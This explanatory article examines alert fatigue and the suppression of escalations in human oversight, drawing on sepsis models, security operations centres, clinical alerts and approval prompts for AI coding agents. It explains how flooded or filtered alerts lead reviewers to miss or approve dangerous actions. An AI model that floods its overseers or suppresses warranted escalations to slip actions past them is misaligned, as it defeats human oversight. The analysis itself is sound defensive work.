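# Alert fatigue in the human oversight of AI: flooded and suppressed escalations

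## Escalation to a human, and why most alerts are false alarms

Many automated systems handle routine cases on their own and pass doubtful ones to a human reviewer. This handover is called escalation, and it may take the form of an alert, an approval prompt or a written report. Developers of AI agents, hospitals and computer security teams all rely on escalation as a safeguard, but it can fail in two ways. Reviewers may receive so many cases that they stop examining them properly, which is known as alert fatigue, or an important case may never reach them.

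Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that can run commands on a computer) to free some disk space on a server. The agent lists the folders, finds 40 gigabytes of old log files and writes a command to delete them, `rm -rf /srv/shop/logs`. Before the command runs, the agent's software shows it to the programmer, who can allow or deny it. The deletion is very probably harmless, but it could erase the only record of last week's payments, and the prompt looks the same either way. To tell the difference, the programmer has to know what is in the folder or go and look.

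### The path of an escalation

A prompt like that is one step in a process that starts with an event, here the proposed command. A detector assesses the event using either a fixed rule ("any command that deletes a whole folder") or a trained model that produces a risk score. If there is a score, the detector escalates the case when the score is above a set threshold. An automated filter may then close, block, merge or rank cases before anybody reads them. The remaining cases wait in a queue for the reviewer. After the reviewer decides, a person or system still has to act on the decision.

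The programmer's version of this chain has no filter and a queue of one. The chain is longer in a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's network for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven such centres and found that the centres followed a similar process. Security tools send alerts to a central platform, which combines them with system logs and background data and raises an alarm. An analyst then uses knowledge of that network to judge whether the alarm is real.

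Alahmadi and colleagues open their paper with the 2013 attack on Target, the US retailer, in which attackers put malware on the company's network to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had installed months earlier raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore escalated it to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common because false alarms have made most centres too distrustful of the tools to let them act alone.

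Flooding occurs when the detector and its threshold send more escalations to the queue than reviewers can examine properly. Suppression is the loss of a warranted escalation before it reaches someone able to act, and it can happen at any stage. The detector may not flag the case, the threshold may be too high, a filter may close the case, or the first reviewer may pass it to a team that doesn't act on it. Either failure can be accidental or deliberate.

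The chain varies with who the reviewer is and how much time they have. Agents that ask for approval ask their own user before they act. Monitors, often AI models themselves, check what another AI system writes or does and report suspicious behaviour to staff, who may read the report minutes or days later. AI tools in hospitals and security centres raise alerts about something other than the AI, such as a patient's blood results or a login from an odd place. The same arithmetic applies to all three. Most of the measurements here come from hospitals and security teams because they have counted their alerts the longest.

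### Precision and the base rate

A false alarm is an escalation of a harmless case. A miss is a harmful case that the detector, a filter or the reviewer lets through. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and precision is the share of escalated cases that are harmful.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, with the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. A detector can have a false-alarm rate of 5% while 98% of its alerts are false, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

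Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects the quantities. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the detector flags) and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line counts the real alerts. The bottom line counts all alerts, the real ones plus the false ones.

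Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, so *b* is 0.1%. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and flags 5% of the 9,990 safe actions, so it produces about 500 false alarms and 9 real ones, even though most people would call it a good detector. Someone who spends a minute on each alert has 8.5 hours of work and finds a real problem in fewer than one alert in fifty. The organisation can raise the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.5% of the safe actions, but it then catches only 7 of the dangerous ones.

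| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Safe actions flagged, of 9,990 | about 500 | about 50 |
| Total alerts | about 509 | about 57 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Review time at one minute each | 8.5 hours | 57 minutes |
| Dangerous actions that nobody sees | 1 | 3 |

The higher threshold saves seven and a half hours of reading a day, but two more dangerous actions run without anyone being asked. At the lower threshold, catching each of those actions means reading about 225 more false alarms, which takes nearly four hours. That time is well spent if the action would have leaked a customer database, but wasted if it would have deleted a scratch folder.

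The table also overstates the benefit of the lower threshold, because it counts a dangerous action as caught once the detector flags it, even though a reviewer still has to notice it. The lower threshold flags 9 dangerous actions and the higher one flags 7, or 78% as many. If reading 509 alerts instead of 57 makes the reviewer more than about 22% less likely to spot a real one, the lower threshold stops fewer dangerous actions than the higher one.

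Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the organisation needs a better detector. According to the formula, for half of the alerts to be real while the detector still catches 9 in 10 real cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. As a rule of thumb, an alert is as likely to be real as false only when the false-alarm rate is about as low as the base rate.

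### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This is an old result in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

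He then imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably has other duties. It generates a million log records a day. Perhaps two intrusions occur daily and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million show signs of an attack. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, its precision is 66%. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, precision drops to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, which still sounds low, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection, and by then, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off."

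The false-alarm rate therefore limits such a system far more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease over time, because faster computers would produce more log records while intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

He also calculated the probability that all is well when the alarm stays silent. It is near 100% whatever the detection rate, because 99.998% of records in this installation are harmless. A detector that never fired would score about as well, so the high figure mostly reflects how rare the problem is and is little evidence of how good the detector is.

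Axelsson's calculation is sound, but two of its inputs are assumptions. One is the base rate, which he thought plausible but could not measure. The other is how many false alarms a person will tolerate. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also cites a 1948 source for the security lore that a burglar does best to tackle an alarm system during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

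A single average base rate can also mislead. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker may attempt a dozen dangerous actions in an hour, and an alert in that session is far more likely to be real than the daily average suggests. A detector that uses this context can apply a more accurate *b*, so the formula gives a better estimate of whether an alert is real.

### A sepsis alarm that over-alerted and missed cases

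The best-documented test of the same arithmetic on an AI product comes from hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, meaning an independent test on their own patients. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 were sepsis cases. This is a precision of 12%, a figure also cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). The model missed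 the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), so the same setting produced both a flood of false alarms and many missed cases.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but it could not have reduced the misses, since a patient whose score never reached 6 would not have reached a higher number either. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients.

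In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found that it outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. To compare the versions fairly, they chose thresholds at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Precision was then 13% to 26% across sites, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

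The differences between the sites show how the base rate affects precision, the share of alerts that prove real. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best detector of the four, wrongly flagging only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But precision was higher in Oregon, at 26% versus 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there. Anyone who compared the two sites by precision alone would have picked the weaker detector.

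The 13% to 26% applies to whole hospital stays, with a stay counted as flagged the first time its score crosses the threshold. Since the model keeps producing scores, Wong and colleagues also treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Counted that way, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. In a simulation, this cut the total substantially, but precision remained low.

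These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when Version 2 gives no reliable score unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, about 70 had a usable score and the model flagged about 42 of them in time, so it caught about 42% of all cases rather than the nominal 60%.

The alerts in that study were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases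 against false alarms, the model caught 82.4% of cases with a precision of 11.4%. When they switched from the research definition of sepsis to the one used for US hospital quality reporting, precision at the corresponding threshold dropped to 6.8%. A preprint of June 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports a precision of 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or about 24 for each true one.

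Version 2 catches many of the sepsis cases the old model missed, but most of its alerts are still false. Sepsis occurs in only 2% to 7% of encounters, so a detector would have to be exceptionally accurate for most of its alerts to be true.

### What reaches security analysts

Security centres deal with far rarer events, and some of the false-alarm rates quoted for them are startling. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. The analyst told them that 99% of the alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them." In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one respondent reported that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

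The interviews showed that much of what analysts call a false positive is a *benign trigger*, meaning that the rule matched exactly what its author wanted it to match, but the activity had a legitimate reason. One analyst described a rule that correctly reports every outdated copy of Java, in companies that knowingly run many of them. The programmer's log deletion is similar. A rule against deleting whole folders would correctly flag it, and the programmer would have good reason to click "allow".

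To a reviewer, a benign trigger is still a false alarm, since checking it takes time and leads to nothing. But it needs a different remedy, because better detection of folder deletions won't help if the missing information is whether anyone needs the folder.

The best measurements of what triggers security alerts come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications logged between 2018 and 2022. They compared the alerts with forensic reports on the 11 successful attacks in that period. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. Harmless activity triggered 49%, and failed attack attempts triggered at least 27%.

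Precision here depends on what counts as a real problem. More than a quarter of the alerts were real if failed break-in attempts count, but only one in 10,000 was if the break-in had to succeed. Both definitions are reasonable, because a defender may learn from a failed attempt who is probing the network, but seldom needs to respond to it.

The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a team of nine. At a minute each, reading even 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours, but nine people on eight-hour shifts have only 72 hours a day between them. From 2020, the centre had an automatic filter that blocked suspicious addresses for a subset of the alerts without human approval.

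Despite that volume, 4 of the 11 successful attacks were undetectable from the network alerts. Like the first sepsis model, the system overwhelmed its readers and missed a large part of what it was meant to find. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one research centre with an unusually open network cannot represent all others, and they had no access to alerts from individual machines, which might have revealed some of the four.

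Figures from companies that sell security products need more care. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* quotes a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 46% of alerts prove to be false positives. The figure may be accurate, but Vectra AI and Microsoft both sell tools to the teams that have the problem. As quoted, it also doesn't separate detector errors from benign triggers, so it can't be compared directly with the 49% from the supercomputing centre.

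### Causes and remedies in security centres

The sizeable literature on this problem includes "Alert fatigue in security operations centres", a survey by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris in *ACM Computing Surveys* (2025). Newer work on automated triage, such as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), cites the survey. The interviews and logs above point to several causes, beginning with the detection rules themselves. Rule writers make them broad to catch variants of an attack, so the rules also flag harmless traffic. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on the design of such rules, cites research ranking this lack of specificity as a bigger problem for analysts than gaps in coverage.

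Incentives also encourage false alarms. Some centres monitor networks for paying customers, and an engineer at one of them told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm. A missed attack can make the centre look incompetent, while the customer bears most of the burden of a needless report.

Poor communication causes some false alarms. One team investigated a surge of odd network traffic that came from a new security tool. Neither the team nor the networking staff at the next desks had known about the tool.

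Alahmadi and colleagues describe how false alarms also exhaust analysts and dull their response to alarms, and suggest that Target's team may have been sceptical of the crucial warning for this reason. Yang and colleagues found that people were the bottleneck throughout. In the centre's 20-year record, 65% of the successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate, and the work after an attack lasted 53 days on average.

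Most proposed remedies add a filter. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of research on software that sorts, ranks and links alerts, and adds context to them, before an analyst sees them. These filters can save a lot of work. *Ruling the Unruly* repeats the criticism that they are "end of pipe" solutions, which clean up a huge volume of poor alerts instead of preventing them. The alternative is to fix the rules that generate the alerts, with help from people who know the network.

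Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold furniture, including a "drop table", apparently the kind with a folding side. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to enter into web forms to destroy data, so the alarm for that attack went off every time the shop sold a table. The analysts thought the rule was poor, but they couldn't turn it off because it also detected real attacks.

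## What repeated false alarms do to the people who review them

The term "alert fatigue" covers several different problems. A reviewer may have too little time for each case, may have stopped noticing a message that appears every day, may be losing concentration after watching for a long time, or may have learned that the alarm is usually wrong. Reviewers also miss rare things more often than common ones, even when rested. The cause matters because a remedy for one problem may not work for another, as when rest helps a tired reviewer but not one who correctly expects the next alarm to be false.

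### Long watches

Laboratory research on lapses of attention during long watches began with the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied them at the request of Britain's Royal Air Force. In work he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

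Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a target from a non-target, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target. Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Observers may also stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or half asleep. According to the review, the evidence for a real loss of sensitivity has been challenged, partly because observers in many of the experiments raised so few false alarms that the explanations are hard to separate.

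Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief signal as it appeared. Someone reviewing an approval prompt or a security alert can usually look at it for as long as they like, so momentary lapses of attention should matter less. But reviewers rarely see what they are looking for, and having plenty of time doesn't protect them from that problem.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in a cluttered picture made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a picture had none.

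*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the current explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before they report one and give up the search sooner. Both habits are reasonable, because if 99 pictures in 100 are empty, guessing that a picture is empty will usually be right.

The best test on professionals comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read contained a cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed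 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the session.

The two settings differed in the share of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made the radiologists less careful, since no patient depended on the result. That is plausible, but people who know they are being tested may also try harder.

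The share of targets in a reviewer's queue is the detector's precision, so the effect of rarity matters when choosing a threshold. In the earlier example of agents that take 10,000 actions a day, the benefit of the lower threshold would disappear if the reviewer's detection rate fell by more than about 22%. The radiologists' detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, a relative drop of 20%, and the rate in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment fell by 25%. Drops of this size are big enough to matter. However, precision in the example falls only from 12% to 2%, a much smaller change than from 50% to 1%, so the loss from rarity alone would probably be smaller too.

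An average can also hide how often people miss the rarest items. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who reliably catches common dangerous commands may therefore still miss one that turns up once a year.

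People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that they had answered too hastily. In later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, however, letting people correct their responses did not remove the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity made no difference even to novices, possibly because the task was easy. When the effect does occur, it is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and his co-workers, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, which also led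 them to raise more false alarms.

### Alarms that have been wrong before

The person in those experiments had to find the target unaided. An alert signals that something is wrong, and reviewers learn how often that signal is correct. Researchers call it the "cry-wolf" effect when false alarms make people respond more slowly to real ones or ignore alarms altogether. The name is associated with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on false alarms in 1984.

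One possible effect of repeated false alarms is *probability matching*, in which people answer about the same share of alarms as have turned out to be real. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton described this behaviour in a 1995 paper on alarms of varying reliability. It is a poor strategy unless people can tell which alarms are real. If one alarm in four is real and someone answers one in four at random, they catch a quarter of the real ones, and three-quarters of the alarms they answer are false. They would do better to answer every alarm if a miss would be serious, or none if it wouldn't.

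The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, *compliance* and *reliance*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as none does. A programmer complies by stopping to check a command because a warning appeared, and relies on the system by letting every unflagged command run without reading it.

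In theory, compliance (acting on alerts) should depend on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance (trusting silence) should depend on the share of silences that are correct. When harm is rare, nearly all silences are correct, as Axelsson's calculation showed for intrusion detection. A perfectly rational reviewer would then be slow to act on alerts and quick to trust silence, so nobody would be looking for harm the detector misses.

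Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses only reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and three had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One group's aid was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these made only false alarms and the other only misses, and the students knew which kind to expect.

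| Aid | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Accuracy (*d′*) | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Makes false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Makes misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Here *d′* measures how well people told real failures from normal readings, and higher is better. The students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no aid.

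That aid also signaled every real failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until they got an alarm. But even when there was no alarm, they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge anyway. False alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

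Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. The gauge results clearly support this, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the joystick task. The conditions also favored the aid that missed failures. Failures were so common that it was worth continuing to look for them, and checking the gauge took a second or two. A nurse or a security analyst may need several minutes to check a case, and would have to search hundreds of unflagged cases to find what the detector had missed. The false-alarm problem was also milder than with the first sepsis model at Michigan. In the study, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were real, compared with 12% of the Michigan model's.

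Other experiments found different side effects. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less, but their flying improved, perhaps because they gave the alerts less attention. At least one other experiment found that misses also reduce compliance slightly. The drop in compliance after false alarms is the most consistent result.

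The students in Dixon and colleagues' study also accepted 35% of the false alarms, although they knew the aid raised them and could look at the gauge. Some of these errors may have been misreadings of a bad gauge. Others look like automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system proposes without enough checking. The same person can therefore hesitate over real alarms and still accept false ones.

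Fatigue and automation bias can offset each other when an alert warns of a danger, because fatigue leads the reviewer to dismiss the alert and automation bias leads them to believe it. But when an AI agent asks permission to run a command, both lead the reviewer to click "allow".

### Overload and repetition in a clinic

Experiments with students last an hour or two, but *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The study compared how well two explanations for alert fatigue fitted the data.

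One of two possible explanations for alert fatigue is overload, meaning that clinicians receive more information than they have the time and attention to sort. If this is right, they would accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients and more alerts that tell them nothing new. The other is desensitisation, in which people get used to an alert and stop responding to it. A new alert would then work best in its first months and become less effective afterwards. The remedy for overload is to cut useless alerts, and the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

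The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The researchers couldn't judge by hand which of so many alerts were useful, so they counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

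Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about the same share of alerts as the others. But a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses also accepted fewer reminders, though this result narrowly lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

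If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding more soon reduces the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who get many reminders may differ in other ways. One sign of this is that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted *more* of their reminders. The researchers had not expected that and suspected an unmeasured difference between patients.

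To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues could follow only six newly introduced reminders, across 46 clinicians. Acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 peaked early and then fell, but later in the season more of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

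The study is good evidence that the number and repetition of alerts matter, but weaker evidence against the other explanations. Visits per year depend on how many days a clinician works at the centres, so a part-time doctor who rushes through every appointment would count as having little work. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have become desensitised to the format long before the six new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which doctors' response rate to an alert asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

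The finding on repeats could also reflect settled decisions rather than fatigue. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. A doctor who decided in March that a patient doesn't need a test has little reason to change their mind in June, which would lower the acceptance rate even if they read every reminder in full.

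The same difficulty affects some of the other evidence for overload. After one children's hospital removed its irrelevant drug alerts, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but removing alerts that everybody overrides lowers the override rate even if nobody changes their behaviour. A randomised trial of public health messages is more convincing because it tested memory. For each extra message per week, the odds that a recipient remembered the content dropped by 41%.

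### What override rates show

Hospitals record every alert that a clinician overrides, so the override rate has become the standard measure of alert fatigue. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts in the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the records that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings.

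Override rates this high can occur even when reviewers read every alert carefully, though many people infer that nobody is reading them. Suppose that 1,000 alerts include 50 real problems, and that two doctors each override 950, a rate of 95%. The first reads carefully and accepts exactly the 50 real ones. The second clicks without reading and accepts 50 at random, which on average would catch only two or three of the real problems.

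Telling such doctors apart requires checking whether their overrides were right. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors did this using patient records and published guidelines. They judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share varied greatly with the type of alert, ranging from 63% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 95% for interactions between two drugs.

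In one of these studies, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians treating American outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. A manager who looked only at override rates would have worried more about the allergy alerts, even though clinicians were nearly always right to override them.

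These judgements are imprecise. Within a study, the people who checked the overrides agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, which may explain part of the very wide range for drug interactions. Under some criteria, an override was acceptable if the doctor had promised to monitor the patient and the plan was medically reasonable.

Allergy alerts show why so many overrides are correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, usually after the allergy was recorded.

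Masud and colleagues also compared patients who had received the drug before with patients who had no record of receiving it. A doctor who weighs each alert should be more cautious with the second group, but the override rates were almost the same, at 98.9% and 98.8%. The override rate for alerts about life-threatening reactions was 98.5%. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. The most common recorded reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't prove that the doctor considered the interaction.

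Most of the overrides were probably correct, and many doctors probably made them without reading the alert. When nearly every alert is false, a doctor who always clicks "override" is right nearly every time, so neither the doctor nor the hospital gets much feedback that anything is wrong.

The harm occurs in the remaining cases. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at injuries from medication, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries. For allergy alerts, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study that had measured patient outcomes, which concluded that overridden alerts seldom led to injury.

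### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control provides a test of whether false alarms always make people ignore real ones. Controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five control facilities. The tracks showed whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long this took.

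Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Air traffic controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates did not ignore more of the true alerts or respond to them later, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often already acted before the alert appeared.

This last detail probably explains the result. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so the alert mostly repeats what they already know, and they can recognise a false one at a glance. A security analyst usually learns of an event from the alert itself. The programmer who gets a prompt about deleting a folder is in between, since they know the project but may not have followed what the agent was doing.

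The study is a limited test of the cry-wolf effect because it compares false-alert rates at only five facilities, and more than half of the alerts were true. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and classed 313 as false. Controllers who see two true alerts in eleven months may well behave differently from those whose alerts are true more than half the time.

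*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route air traffic control centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. It based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. That method is sensible if controllers are attentive, but it can't show whether they are, because a true alert that a tired controller ignored could be counted as a nuisance.

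### Telling fatigue from judgement

To tell fatigue from good judgement, an organisation needs to know which alerts were real, independently of what the reviewer did. It can then track the share of real alerts that reviewers dismiss as the queue grows or the shift goes on. If that share rises, the extra load is making their reviews worse. If reviewers dismiss more alerts overall but still catch the real ones, they are coping well with a bad detector.

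An easier check is whether reviewers' decisions depend on the alert's content. Attentive reviewers should treat a serious warning differently from a trivial one, though the doctors in Alabama barely did. If reviewers treat both the same, they may be inattentive, or the "serious" warnings may be just as worthless as the trivial ones. Either way, those alerts are worth checking by hand.

Review speed is harder to interpret. An analyst who closes an alert in three seconds may not have read it, or may have seen the same harmless backup job every night for a year. The air traffic controllers would also have looked inattentive to anyone who counted only what they did after the alert.

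The main obstacle is the shortage of real cases. At a precision of 1%, a thousand alerts contain about ten real problems, and the difference between missing one and missing three could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues got around this by adding known cancers. No radiologist reported recognising an added case, but adding 100 mammograms without distorting the normal mix took nine months.

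## Approval prompts in AI agents: how often people catch a dangerous action

Evans and colleagues used hidden cancers to test 14 radiologists. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported a much larger test on the same principle. In that test, 1,053 people each approved or refused an agent's actions during a coding session. One of the actions each person saw was dangerous, and only 143 people refused it. The implications for ordinary users depend on what a prompt shows, how many prompts came before it and what the person stood to lose.

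### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent acts only by writing requests, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A program around the model, called the harness, carries out these requests on the user's computer and controls whether they need the user's approval first.

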